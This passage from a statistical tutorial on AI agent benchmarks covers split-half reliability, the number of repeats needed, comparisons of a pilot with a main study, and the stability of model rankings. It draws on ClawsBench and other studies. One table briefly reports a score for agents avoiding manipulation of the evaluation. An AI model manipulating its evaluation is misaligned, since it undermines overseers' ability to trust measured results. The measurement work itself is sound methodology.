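| Unsafe actions | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.843 |
| Safe completion | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.897 |

The two derivations agree to within about 0.01. This is expected because every row of the published table uses random selections from the same 30 runs, so the agreement confirms little beyond the arithmetic. The single-run values are intraclass correlations and lie on either side of 0.48, the value Li and colleagues report for the pilot. They do not say which score they used.

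The correction is appropriate when a study reports results from all the runs that it split. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text in a prompt changed language models' success on each question, using 20 attempts with the text and 20 without. The correlation between halves averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and 0.50 on HLE, a much harder test. The paper corrected these values upward, to at least 0.75 for every model on MMLU-Pro, because its main results used all 20 attempts. The ClawsBench main study had only as many runs per task as one half, so the correction is not appropriate for its results.

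A reliability of 0.73 leaves considerable noise in the score of a single task. In the main study, the pilot condition had a task success rate of 26 per cent, an unsafe action rate of 48 per cent and a safe completion rate of 20 per cent. Given these averages and the single-run values above, the typical error of a five-run task score is about 18 percentage points for unsafe actions and 13 for each of the other two metrics.

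Extreme scores are the most misleading, because they usually owe something to luck. A standard adjustment is to take

R × the task's score + (1 − R) × the average score.

If the agent acted unsafely in all five runs of a task, the adjusted estimate is 0.73 × 100 + 0.27 × 48, or about 86 per cent. If it never did, the estimate is about 13 per cent. So five runs without an unsafe action are weak evidence that a task is safe for this agent.

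None of this invalidates the main results of ClawsBench. Li and colleagues say that scores for individual tasks are noisy at five repeats, especially for the safety metrics, and they base their conclusions on averages over tasks. They also say that the ranking of conditions remains stable, but a pilot with only one condition can't show that.

### Repeats needed for a target

The formula also gives the number of repeats needed to reach a chosen reliability R:

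repeats = (R / (1 − R)) × ((1 − ICC) / ICC).

The first factor is 4 for a target of 0.8 and 9 for a target of 0.9, so the higher target always requires a little over twice as many runs. The next table shows the formula's results, rounded up, for the single-run values derived from the pilot.

| Metric | Repeats for 0.7 | Repeats for 0.8 | Repeats for 0.9 | Repeats for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 2 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
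| Unsafe actions | 5 | 8 | 17 | 36 |
| Safe completion | 3 | 5 | 11 | 22 |

With five repeats per task, split-half reliability reaches 0.8 for two of the three metrics but not for unsafe actions, the metric a safety evaluator is most likely to care about.

The reliability targets are conventions. The five-run reliability of unsafe actions is only "moderate" by the thresholds that Mustahsan and colleagues borrowed, where "good" starts at 0.75. With a target of 0.7, five runs would be enough for all three metrics.

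It is better to base the target reliability on the decision the scores will inform. A team that wants a rough list of tasks to investigate can work with 0.7, because it will reread the runs anyway, but a team that plans to drop every task with a perfect safety record needs a much higher reliability. The square root of the reliability is the correlation between measured scores and true success probabilities, so a reliability of 0.73 gives a correlation of 0.85, and 0.9 gives 0.95.

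### Uncertainty from having about 20 tasks

The standard deviations in the published table measure how much the result changes when the same 1,200 runs are randomly selected and split in half in different ways, so they are not margins of error. They shrink as k grows partly because the selection varies less, and at k = 30 every split uses all the runs. With 1,000 splits, the average is accurate to about 0.002 as a summary of these runs, but more splits would add no information about other tasks.

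The number of tasks matters far more. No metric uses both safety and non-safety tasks, so each correlation covers only about 20 tasks. Fisher's transformation, a standard method, gives an approximate 95 per cent interval for a correlation r over n tasks by converting r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting back. With 20 tasks, the interval is about 0.70 to 0.95 for a half-to-half correlation of 0.87, 0.42 to 0.89 for 0.73, and 0.57 to 0.92 for 0.81.

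Those intervals are somewhat too wide for ClawsBench, because they apply to one pair of five-run halves and the pilot had 30 runs per task. The previous section's approximation for the standard error of the intraclass correlation accounts for the extra runs. For unsafe actions, it gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.19 to 0.51 for single-run reliability. The number of repeats needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 then ranges from 4 to 17, with 8 as the best estimate. For task success, the range is 2 to 6 repeats.

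Both approximations assume roughly normal data, but many task scores are 0 or 1, so the limits are only a guide. They still show that a pilot with 30 runs of about 20 tasks can tell whether a benchmark needs a handful of repeats or fifty, but not whether it needs five or eight.

### Pilots on one agent and repeats for another

Like the intraclass correlation, reliability depends on how widely success probabilities vary across tasks, so a pilot's result for one agent may not hold for another. *Procedures in employment psychology* gives the classic example with people: a test with a reliability of 0.50 in one group should reach 0.87 in a group whose scores have twice the standard deviation, even though each person's score is equally noisy in both groups.

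Counts from *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, give a more extreme example. It ran the model Astra five times on each of 50 tasks. The agent earned full credit in all five runs of 42 tasks, in four runs of two tasks, and in no runs of six. From these counts, the corrected method gives a reliability of 0.98 for the five-run scores. Nearly all the between-task variance comes from the six tasks that the agent always failed. Without them, the reliability is 0, because one failure on each of two tasks is no more variation than chance would produce.

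If an agent scores the same on every task, as Opus did on OpenClaw without skills or a meta prompt, the correlation between halves is undefined.

A pilot therefore needs an agent that sometimes passes and sometimes fails. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, for its repeated runs because a stronger or weaker one would have hidden the variation. Of 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user, the agent passed 15 in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16.

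ClawsBench's choice of Flash-Lite had a similar effect for task success, but Flash-Lite's unsafe action rate of 48 per cent in the main study was the highest of all 33 conditions. The 95 per cent confidence intervals that Li and colleagues give for each condition allow a rough check of how well the pilot carries over. Each interval is computed from the spread of the condition's task scores. For n tasks, the variance of those scores is about n × (interval width/3.92)². Subtracting it from μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average rate, leaves the run noise, after a small adjustment for having only five runs. The reliability can then be calculated from the score variance and the run noise. The next table gives these derived results. In the last four rows, the agent ran on OpenClaw with both skills and the meta prompt.

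| Condition | Task success | Unsafe actions | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot condition, in the main study | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The published intervals are rounded to whole percentage points, which alone can shift some of the unsafe-action values by about 0.1. In the first row, the method's values are within 0.08 of those derived from the pilot, which suggests the method is good enough for a rough comparison.

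For task success, reliability in all four OpenClaw conditions is higher than the pilot implied, so five repeats were a safer choice than Li and colleagues' evidence suggested. Opus in particular tends to pass a task nearly always or never, so its results vary little between runs. Reliability for unsafe actions does not follow the same pattern, with estimates of 0.97 for Opus and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No one could have predicted from the pilot which agents would need more runs.

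### Errors that several runs share

The derivation assumed that noise is independent between runs. Anything that affects every run of a task equally counts as part of the task's true score. If a faulty grader rejects a correct answer every time, the task's score is perfectly reliable but wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

Brown raised a version of this problem in 1910. According to Traub, Brown objected to Spearman's related work on correcting correlations, arguing that measurement errors are not truly random. Spearman replied that if errors were linked, as when a person is ill while taking both tests, the investigator should design a better experiment.

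A fault that lasts for a whole batch of runs can raise the split-half estimate when it should lower it. If one service responds slowly all afternoon, for example, the tasks that use it fail more often in both random halves. Random halves also hide a fault that affects only part of the batch, because each half mixes early and late runs. An evaluator who has recorded when each run took place can look for such a fault by also comparing the first half of the runs with the second. A much lower correlation than random halves give suggests that something changed during the study.

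No split of one batch of runs can reveal what would change in the next, as the second set of runs by Sediqin and colleagues showed. Detecting such changes requires running the tasks again at another time, as Li and colleagues did when they repeated the pilot condition in their main study.

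## Checking a short main study against a long pilot

An evaluator who has run a long pilot and then a shorter main study can compare them using the pilot-to-main correlation. For a condition that appears in both, the evaluator computes each task's score in each study, then correlates the two sets of scores across tasks.

Split-half reliability also correlates two sets of task scores, but both come from one batch of runs. The pilot-to-main correlation uses runs from two occasions, so noisy scores lower it, and so do changes to the model, the service or the tasks between the pilot and the main study.

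Companies sometimes change a deployed model without telling its users, as earlier studies listed in *Silent Updates* (2026) document. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible extreme case from an experiment on agents that adapt to an evaluator's feedback. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, eight repetitions in May 2026 gave values between 0.74 and 1.74 on the main measure. Eight more in June, under the same dated model name, all gave exactly 0. The paper attributes this to a silent update, though a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce the zeros.

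Smaller shifts can happen from one day to the next. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots rate the same items twice a day. For every model, ratings differed more between consecutive days than within the same day. The chatbots could search the web, and the ratings were collected in the weeks before an election, so some of this drift may have come from the news. ClawsBench's fixed databases rule out that source of drift but not a change in the model.

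### The ClawsBench comparison

Li and colleagues repeated the pilot condition in their main study, with five runs per task instead of 30. Across the 40 tasks in both studies, the correlation between mean scores was 0.918. The mean absolute difference between a task's two scores was 0.159, and six tasks differed by more than 0.3. They concluded that the ranking of the tasks is stable across repeat counts.

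To interpret a correlation of 0.918 or a 0.3 change in a task's score, an evaluator needs to know what run noise would produce if nothing had changed.

### The correlation that noise alone would give

Suppose each task keeps the same success probability on both occasions. Its pilot score and its main score are then that probability plus independent noise, so their covariance is the between-task variance, T. If the pilot scores have reliability R₁ and the main scores R₂, their variances are T/R₁ and T/R₂. The expected correlation is therefore

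T / √(T/R₁ × T/R₂) = √(R₁ × R₂).

This is called the attenuation formula because noise attenuates, or weakens, a correlation. If both studies have the same number of runs, it gives the reliability of either one.

The next table applies the formula to the reliabilities from the previous section.

| Metric | Reliability, 30 runs | Reliability, 5 runs (derived) | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
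| Task success | 0.977 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Unsafe actions | 0.943 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Safe completion | 0.964 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The short main study limits the expected correlation between the two studies. For unsafe actions, a pilot with unlimited runs would raise it only from 0.83 to 0.85.

The 0.918 can't be compared directly with any row, because Li and colleagues correlated mean scores, not these pass/fail metrics. For a rough comparison, suppose the intraclass correlation of 0.48 they report for the pilot also applies to mean scores. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives reliabilities of 0.97 for 30 runs and 0.82 for five, so the expected correlation is 0.89. With 40 tasks, Fisher's transformation gives a 95 per cent interval around 0.918 of about 0.85 to 0.96, which includes 0.89. The observed correlation is therefore about what an unchanged agent would produce.

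If success probabilities did change between the studies, the expected correlation becomes

c × √(R₁ × R₂),

where c is the correlation between the old and new probabilities. Dividing the observed correlation by √(R₁ × R₂) gives an estimate of c. This is Spearman's correction, the one Brown objected to. For ClawsBench it gives 0.918/0.89, or 1.03. A true correlation can't exceed 1, but an estimate can when both numbers in the division are uncertain. At the lower end of the interval, c would still be about 0.95.

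The 0.918 is also higher than the main study's reliability, because one of the two sets of scores came from 30 runs. If nothing changed between the pilot and the main study, squaring 0.918 and dividing by the pilot's reliability gives a reliability of about 0.87 for the five-run mean scores.

### The size of gap that noise alone would give

For a pass/fail task with success probability p, the gap between a 30-run score and a five-run score has a standard deviation of

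√(p(1 − p) × (1/30 + 1/5)).

At p = 0.5, the gap's standard deviation is 0.24. The average size of a normally distributed gap is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so noise alone gives an average gap of about 0.19, and a gap above 0.3 about a fifth of the time. Nearly all of this noise comes from the five-run score.

Gaps can be twice as large on safety tasks, whose scores range from −1 to 1. If an agent scores −1 in half its runs and 1 in the other half, the average gap is about 0.39, and it exceeds 0.3 more than half the time. On tasks where the agent always gets the same score, the gap is zero.

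The 40 ClawsBench tasks are a mix of these cases, so an average gap of 0.159 and six gaps above 0.3 are unsurprising and are not evidence that the agent changed.

### Problems that a high correlation can miss

**A general rise or fall.** Adding 0.2 to every task's score leaves the correlation exactly the same. Li and colleagues give the average size of the differences but not their average with the sign kept, so the published figures allow an overall shift of up to 0.159 in either direction. The remedy is to report the mean difference with a confidence interval:

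mean difference ± 1.96 × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences across n tasks. If the ClawsBench differences are roughly normal and centred on zero, s is about 0.2, and the interval extends about 0.06 either side. A comparison of 40 tasks would therefore usually detect an overall shift of 0.1.

A high correlation between the pilot and the main study can hide large errors on a minority of tasks. Tasks that an agent always passes or always fails can keep the correlation high even when the rest are in random order. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. If it had a 50% chance of solving each of those 35 on any run, a 30-run pilot and a five-run main study would still have a correlation of about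 0.93 across all 128 tasks, even though the correlation among the 35 would be 0.

A plot of the differences shows this. Each point is a task, with its pass rate over all 35 runs on the horizontal axis and the difference between its pass rates in the two studies on the vertical axis. The evaluator can add the range that noise would produce, which is widest for tasks with pass rates near 0.5 and narrows towards 0 and 1.

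A gap of a given size is stronger evidence of a real change in some parts of the plot than in others. A task that falls from 15 passes in 30 runs to 1 in 5 has a gap of 0.3, and a drop at least that large would happen by chance more than a fifth of the time. A task that falls from 30 passes in 30 runs to 3 in 5 is more suspicious. If its success probability never changed, both failures would land in the main study only 1.7 per cent of the time. Among 40 tasks, one such result may still be luck, so it is sensible to run that task again.

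ClawsBench's correlation pools non-safety and safety tasks, which have different scoring ranges. If one group scores much lower than the other in both studies, that difference alone raises the correlation. For example, if the correlation is 0.70 within each group and the difference between the group averages accounts for half of the total variance, the pooled correlation is 0.85.

An agent's behaviour on a task can also change without changing its mean score. A safety task averages zero if the agent does nothing, and also if it does serious harm in half its runs and completes the task safely in the rest.

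Separate correlations for task success, unsafe actions and safe completion would deal with both problems, but each would cover only about 20 tasks. For unsafe actions, the 95 per cent interval around the expected correlation of 0.83 is about 0.61 to 0.93, so only a large change would be detectable.

Sediqin and colleagues' second set of runs shows why it helps to look at groups separately. Overall, a much larger share of tasks changed score band than in the first set. But of the 15 tasks that the benchmark had originally recorded as passes, all of which were in both sets, five changed band in each set. Among the other tasks, the share rose from 17 of 72 to 18 of 35.

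The ClawsBench comparison covers only the pilot condition, so it can't show whether another model changed during the study. The only direct check is to repeat some other conditions, preferably including the agent whose results matter most. These repeats don't need 30 runs, because two separate sets of five are enough for a comparison. The expected correlation between the two sets is the five-run reliability.

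### Reruns of unchanged agents

Evaluators can also rerun an unchanged agent without a long pilot, and several did so in 2026. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent software and stored skills twice, three days apart, on the same Retail tasks from τ²-bench. In this benchmark, agents handle requests from simulated customers. The success rate changed by 0.00 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −6.98 to +7.27.

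The measured difference is zero, but the interval also allows a real rise or fall of about seven points. Its endpoints equal 24 and 25 runs out of 344, a total that fits four runs on each of the benchmark split's 86 test tasks. If the differences come only from run noise, narrowing the interval to two points on either side would take about 13 times as many runs.

Yu and colleagues treat differences of a few points on Retail as ordinary variation, even when the confidence interval for a difference excludes zero. Their intervals already allow for run noise, so this extra caution is only necessary if scores also shift from day to day. The rerun showed no sign of such a shift, but it was too imprecise to rule one out.

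In their τ²-bench check, Yu and colleagues report the overall difference with an interval but don't measure agreement on individual tasks, while Li and colleagues report only that agreement for ClawsBench.

Nguyen's rerun used a model on a local workstation, and the software started a run only if digital fingerprints of the code, settings and model files matched the recorded ones. A change in any of these therefore can't explain a difference between rounds. The agent's total on the 128 tasks moved by 1.17 points between rounds. If each round had four of the eight runs per task, the 35 tasks with mixed results would give that difference a standard error of at most about 1.6 points, so noise alone could explain it.

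Totals can also stay fairly close while many individual results change. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) ran one financial research agent seven times on 18 questions, which a judge scored on 149 criteria. The agent met between 105 and 123 criteria per run, a range of 12 percentage points, and met 116 and 109 in the last two runs. From one run to the next, 15 to 28 criteria switched between pass and fail. The automated improvement process being tested would accept a change to the agent if a single run scored at least one point higher, so it could easily accept changes that had no effect.

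Another way to judge the differences between reruns is to compare them with the differences between models. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026) measured both as average score gaps on ten aspects of agents' work. The gap between two runs of the same agent was smaller than the gap between different models on all ten, but sometimes only slightly. On one aspect, the gap was 0.23 between runs and 0.25 between models, so a single run would be weak evidence of which model was better. Scoring the same record twice produced gaps of up to 0.16.

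When people do the grading, a change of graders can look like a change in the agent. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that interviews job applicants. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined, the agent appeared to stop improving. With reviewer differences adjusted for, its quality rose by 0.53 standard deviations over about five months. A pilot and a main study therefore need the same graders, or a shared set of runs that both groups score.

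The agent's quality also changed between logged updates. From the size of those changes, Zhang and Esposito estimate that once an evaluation is about five weeks old, the uncertainty in a forecast from it is as large as the biggest change they saw from an update. They call this figure imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes in one product. It is still a reason to run the main study soon after the pilot and to record the dates of both.

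## Stable ordering of tasks and stable ordering of agents

Split-half reliability and the pilot-to-main correlation both compare one agent's pass rates, the share of runs it passed on each task, across tasks. They show whether a second study would put the tasks in the same order of difficulty for that agent. A leaderboard ranks agents by their average pass rates across all tasks, so its stability depends on how far apart those averages are.

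Reliability therefore applies only to the particular things being compared, which measurement theorists call the objects of measurement. The same set of runs can give a stable ordering of tasks but an unstable ordering of agents, or the reverse.

### The step from tasks to conditions in ClawsBench

Li and colleagues moved from one kind of object to the other when they took the pilot's split-half figures to support a stable ranking of conditions. Their argument seems to be:

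1. In the pilot condition, two random halves of the runs order the tasks in much the same way.
2. Each task's score therefore contains little run noise compared with the differences between tasks.
3. A condition's score is an average of many task scores, so it contains even less noise.
4. A second study would therefore rank the conditions in the same order.

The fourth step also assumes that the conditions' true averages differ by more than the noise left in their measured averages. A pilot with a single condition can't show whether they do.

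Two invented examples show how much depends on the missing premise. Both have 20 tasks and five repeats per task.

In the first case, two agents each have a success probability of 0.95 on ten tasks and 0.05 on the other ten. The reliability of each agent's task scores is 0.96, so a second study would separate the easy tasks from the hard ones almost perfectly. But both agents have a true average of 50 per cent, so either is equally likely to rank first in any study. Run noise typically puts them two or three points apart, which would look like a narrow lead on a leaderboard.

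In the second case, one agent has a success probability of 0.3 on every task and the other has 0.7. The reliability of the task scores is 0 for both agents because the tasks don't differ in difficulty. Yet the agents' average scores are 40 points apart with a standard error of 6.5 points, so fewer than one rerun in a million would reverse their order.

### The noise in a 20-task average

A defender of the fourth step could reply that averaging removes so much noise that the missing premise is nearly always true. The size of the effect is easy to check. With n tasks and k repeats, run noise gives the average a standard error of

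√(run noise / (n × k)).

In the pilot, run noise made up about 42 per cent of the variance in task success between single runs. For a condition with a success rate near 50 per cent, the total variance is about 0.25, so run noise contributes 0.42 × 0.25, or 0.105. The standard error from run noise is then 14.5 percentage points for five repeats of one task and 3.2 points for five repeats of each of 20 tasks.

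That is small compared with the 39 to 63 points that skills and the meta prompt together added to task success on OpenClaw, but not compared with the gaps between the five best models, which are all within 10 points of each other. The next table shows these models' results with skills and the meta prompt. The standard errors come from the published confidence intervals, using the same method as the earlier reliability estimates for these conditions. They are somewhat below 3.2 points because the stronger models' results varied less between runs than the pilot agent's. The last column assumes that the published rates are the true ones.

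| Model on OpenClaw | Task success | Standard error from run noise (derived) | Chance that a rerun puts it below the next model (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 1.8 points | 18% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 2.8 points | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 2.4 points | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 2.5 points | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 2.8 points | |

Based on these figures, all five models would keep their order in only about one rerun in four. Opus and GPT-5.4, which rank at opposite ends, would swap places about once in a thousand reruns. These estimates are optimistic because noise tends to spread measured scores further apart than the true scores.

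The same data also give the reliability of the agent ranking. As with tasks, this is the share of the variance in agents' scores that is not due to run noise.

| Conditions ranked | Task success (derived) | Unsafe actions (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Six models on OpenClaw, with both kinds of help | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| The same without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.58 | 0.93 |

Li and colleagues' claim holds for the 33 conditions as a whole, mainly because agents without help usually score near zero and most fully equipped agents score above 50 per cent. But it doesn't hold for task success among the five best models, which is the comparison a reader choosing a model is likely to care about. Removing Flash-Lite, which trails far behind, lowers the reliability from 0.91 to 0.58, even though the other models' runs are unchanged.

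The column for unsafe actions is more surprising because this metric separates the five best models much better than task success does, even though its task scores were the least reliable in the pilot. The five models' unsafe action rates range from 7 to 23 per cent, while run noise is about two points. If noise made up the same share of the variance as in the pilot, the reliabilities for these five would be 0.88 for unsafe actions and 0.30 for task success.

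These values are rough because they come from only five or six models, and they apply only to reruns of the same tasks. A different set of tasks would add more uncertainty. Li and colleagues' significance tests, covered in a later section, found no clear difference between any two of the five models.

### Generalizability theory

Evaluators can treat all these cases with one method, generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for psychological testing in 1972. The evaluator lists everything that can vary in a study, such as models, harnesses, tasks and runs, and estimates how much variance each contributes, alone and in combination with the others. The evaluator then chooses which objects to rank and sorts the variance into signal and noise. The central ratio is

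reliability = variance of the objects' true scores / (variance of the objects' true scores + variance of the noise that can change their order).

Split-half reliability in ClawsBench estimates this ratio with tasks as the objects and run noise as the only noise.

A ranking doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. A task that is equally hard for every model therefore doesn't affect how the models rank, provided they all attempt it. The ranking can change if a task is hard for one model and easy for another, or if a harness suits one model better than another. Statisticians call such effects interactions.

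In ClawsBench, the gap between two models may depend on the harness. With both kinds of help, GLM-5 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 60 per cent to 56 on OpenClaw but trailed it by 55 to 61 on Claude Code. The gap changed by 10 points, with a standard error of about 5 points from run noise, so luck may account for some of the change.

Such an interaction is signal for a company choosing a complete system, because it wants a model and harness that work well together, but noise for someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

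### Ranking models and ranking systems

*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, by Michael Hardy and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Illinois, applies this theory to 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks are in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that covers 54 models and 13 harnesses. The other 13 contribute a few tasks each to a collection called the Harbor Index. The team counted a model run at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

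For a ranking of models on one benchmark, with n tasks and h harnesses, the ratio becomes

M / (M + MT/n + MH/h + E/(nh)).

M is the variance between models. MT measures how much the models' relative standing changes across tasks, and MH measures how much it changes across harnesses. E is the remaining variance, which includes run noise. When the objects being measured are complete systems, each a model with its harness, MH and the variance between harnesses count as signal, and only variation connected with tasks and runs counts as noise.

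The table gives results for the nine leaderboard benchmarks. The last column is the reliability the model ranking would have if the benchmark had unlimited tasks of the same kind.

| Benchmark | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
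| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Every benchmark ranks complete systems reliably (0.935 to 0.994), but reliability for ranking models ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. A leaderboard for Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out errands on live websites, could list systems in almost exactly the right order and still give little evidence of which model is best.

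Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two harnesses agree when they run the same models on the same tasks. This reliability was 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from published papers.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the estimate of 0.151 runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, typically a general-purpose one and one or two specialist ones, which is little evidence about how harnesses affect models in general. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, only one of the 13 models ran with both harnesses, so the USACO estimate of 0.375 must depend heavily on the assumptions in the statistical model.

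The values also depend on which models the leaderboard includes, just as the ClawsBench ranking depended on Flash-Lite. Hardy and colleagues warn that a cluster of similar frontier models lowers reliability no matter how good the benchmark is.

A reliable ranking doesn't guarantee reliable scores. If a new harness raised every model by ten points, the order would stay the same, but a model could cross a deployment threshold. Counting such shared shifts as noise lowered reliability on all nine benchmarks, bringing it close to zero on several.

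### The limit on gains from more tasks

In the formula for ranking models, more tasks shrink MT/n and E/(nh) but leave MH/h unchanged. With unlimited tasks the ratio therefore rises only to

M / (M + MH/h).

Among the nine benchmarks, unlimited tasks would raise reliability the most on τ-bench Airline, by 0.097. Reliability would rise by only 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks.

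Adding harnesses would help more. The number of harnesses affects this limit in the same way that the number of runs affects the reliability of a task score, so the Spearman–Brown formula applies. Going from two harnesses to ten would raise the limit for Online-Mind2Web from 0.153 to about 0.47, assuming the new harnesses differ from each other as much as the current two do.

Spreading tasks over several benchmarks helps when ranking models across many kinds of work. A model may be unusually good at the particular tasks in one benchmark, and adding more tasks from that benchmark will not average this out.

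Hardy and colleagues' estimates for the nine benchmarks together show how large the effect is. The variance between models is about 0.61. The interaction of model with benchmark adds 0.27, model with harness 0.13, and all three together 0.30. With one benchmark, one harness and unlimited tasks, reliability is

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.47.

With nine benchmarks, the two terms that involve benchmarks shrink to a ninth, and reliability rises to 0.76. The paper's own projections, which hold the total number of tasks fixed, are similar, at about 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine.

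The reliability of the combined ranking depends on which benchmarks it includes as well as how many. Removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced reliability more than removing any other single benchmark. CORE-Bench Hard also separated the models most clearly, especially when they used its specialist harness.

The team also checked how many tasks the combined ranking needs. They drew a random subset of tasks from each benchmark 500 times, ranked the models on the subset, and compared the result with the ranking from all the tasks.

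| Tasks per benchmark | Correlation with full ranking | Same model in first place | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 64% | 7.2 places |
| 15 | 0.93 | 83% | 4.1 places |
| 30 | 0.98 | 99% | 2.4 places |

With 15 tasks per benchmark, the evaluation would cost an estimated 82 per cent less. But the correlations between subset and full rankings overstate how well a ranking would hold up on new tasks, because each subset is part of the full set it is compared with. AssistantBench has only 33 tasks, so a subset of 30 includes nearly all of them. Even with a correlation of 0.93, the average model is four places from its place in the full ranking.

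These results don't show how many repeats a benchmark needs. The leaderboard has too few repeated runs of the same model and harness on the same task to separate run noise from the three-way interaction of model, harness and task, so Hardy and colleagues estimated the two together. Their high values for complete systems therefore already include run noise as a source of error in the ranking. A benchmark with many tasks and large differences between systems can thus rank those systems reliably from mostly single runs.

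### Unsteady verdicts and steady scores

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* provides the repeated runs that the leaderboard lacks. It introduces a benchmark that places a model in a small team where a scripted colleague creates a problem, such as by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a fact the team needs. The benchmark's 240 tasks cover eight aspects of teamwork. Sean Wu and colleagues tested 18 models and ran each test three times with different random seeds.

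Only 80 per cent of the tests gave the same verdict all three times, yet the ranking had a reliability of 0.99 when the team split the tasks in half. Both can be true because the first figure describes single tests, while the second describes averages over many tests.

The chance that three runs of a pass/fail test all agree is 1 − 3p(1 − p), where p is the success probability. If this chance averages 0.80, then p(1 − p) averages 0.067. With three runs on each of 200 scored tasks, run noise then gives a model's overall score a standard error of about one point. The models' scores range from 19.1 to 76.6, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Because the scores are so widely spread, run noise hardly affects the ranking, even if the three runs disagree on one task in five.

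The published 95 per cent intervals extend about four points either side of each score, which is wider than run noise alone would make them. Using them as the measure of noise still gives a reliability of 0.98 across the 18 models, but only about 0.5 among the top four. Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.6 and GPT-6 Astra 76.5, so the benchmark can't show which is the better teammate.

Wu and colleagues' scoring rule also complicates the comparison. They score each model only on the tasks it can solve alone, so that a failure reflects teamwork and not lack of ability. The number of scored tasks therefore varies from 129 to 238 across models, and differences in task difficulty no longer cancel out exactly. They estimated that using the same tasks for every model would change the scores little.

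Agents can rank very differently on one aspect of teamwork than they do overall. Nemotron 3 Ultra came 17th overall but had the highest score for handling conflict, 53 out of 100, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 30.

### Two runs that differ almost as much as two models

On Open-Endedness Bench, agent scores are much less steady. Shi et al. used it to assess how agents do research, from existing logs of other benchmarks' runs. In most of these runs, an agent had ten hours to improve a small language model through further training. A language model extracts the agent's claims and experiments from each log, and a program turns them into scores from 0 to 1. Some scores measure how well the agent handles evidence. Others describe its working habits, and for these a higher score is neither better nor worse.

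The average gaps between scores, some of which an earlier section reported, allow an estimate of how reliably one run ranks the models. If scores are roughly normally distributed, an average gap is proportional to a standard deviation, so the reliability of a single run is about

1 − (gap between two runs of the same agent / gap between two models)².

| What the score measures | Gap between two runs | Gap between two models | Reliability of one run (derived) |
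|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs backed by results | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Experiments that yield usable answers | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Response to contradicted ideas | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Avoiding manipulation of the evaluation | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Share of output spent on actions | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| Share of ideas stated before testing | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

One run is enough to tell which models spend more of their output on actions, but it is weak evidence of which model responds better to contrary evidence. By the Spearman–Brown formula, five runs would raise reliability from 0.15 to about 0.47 for responses to contrary evidence, and from 0.36 to about 0.74 for beliefs backed by results. The figures for contrary evidence are especially uncertain because they come from only 10 pairs of runs and 13 pairs of models.

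Some of the noise comes from the scoring. When the same language model scored the same log twice, the result for contradicted ideas changed by 0.16 on average, which would account for about half of the variance between runs. The result for beliefs backed by results changed by 0.04, which would account for about a tenth. Scoring each log several times and averaging would therefore remove much of the noise from the first measure without new runs, but little from the second.

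## Why runs of the same task must be resampled together

The standard errors in the previous section covered only run noise. Evaluators usually treat the benchmark's tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks and estimate the agent's average over that set. Their confidence interval must then also account for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains. The next section covers when that average is the right thing to estimate.

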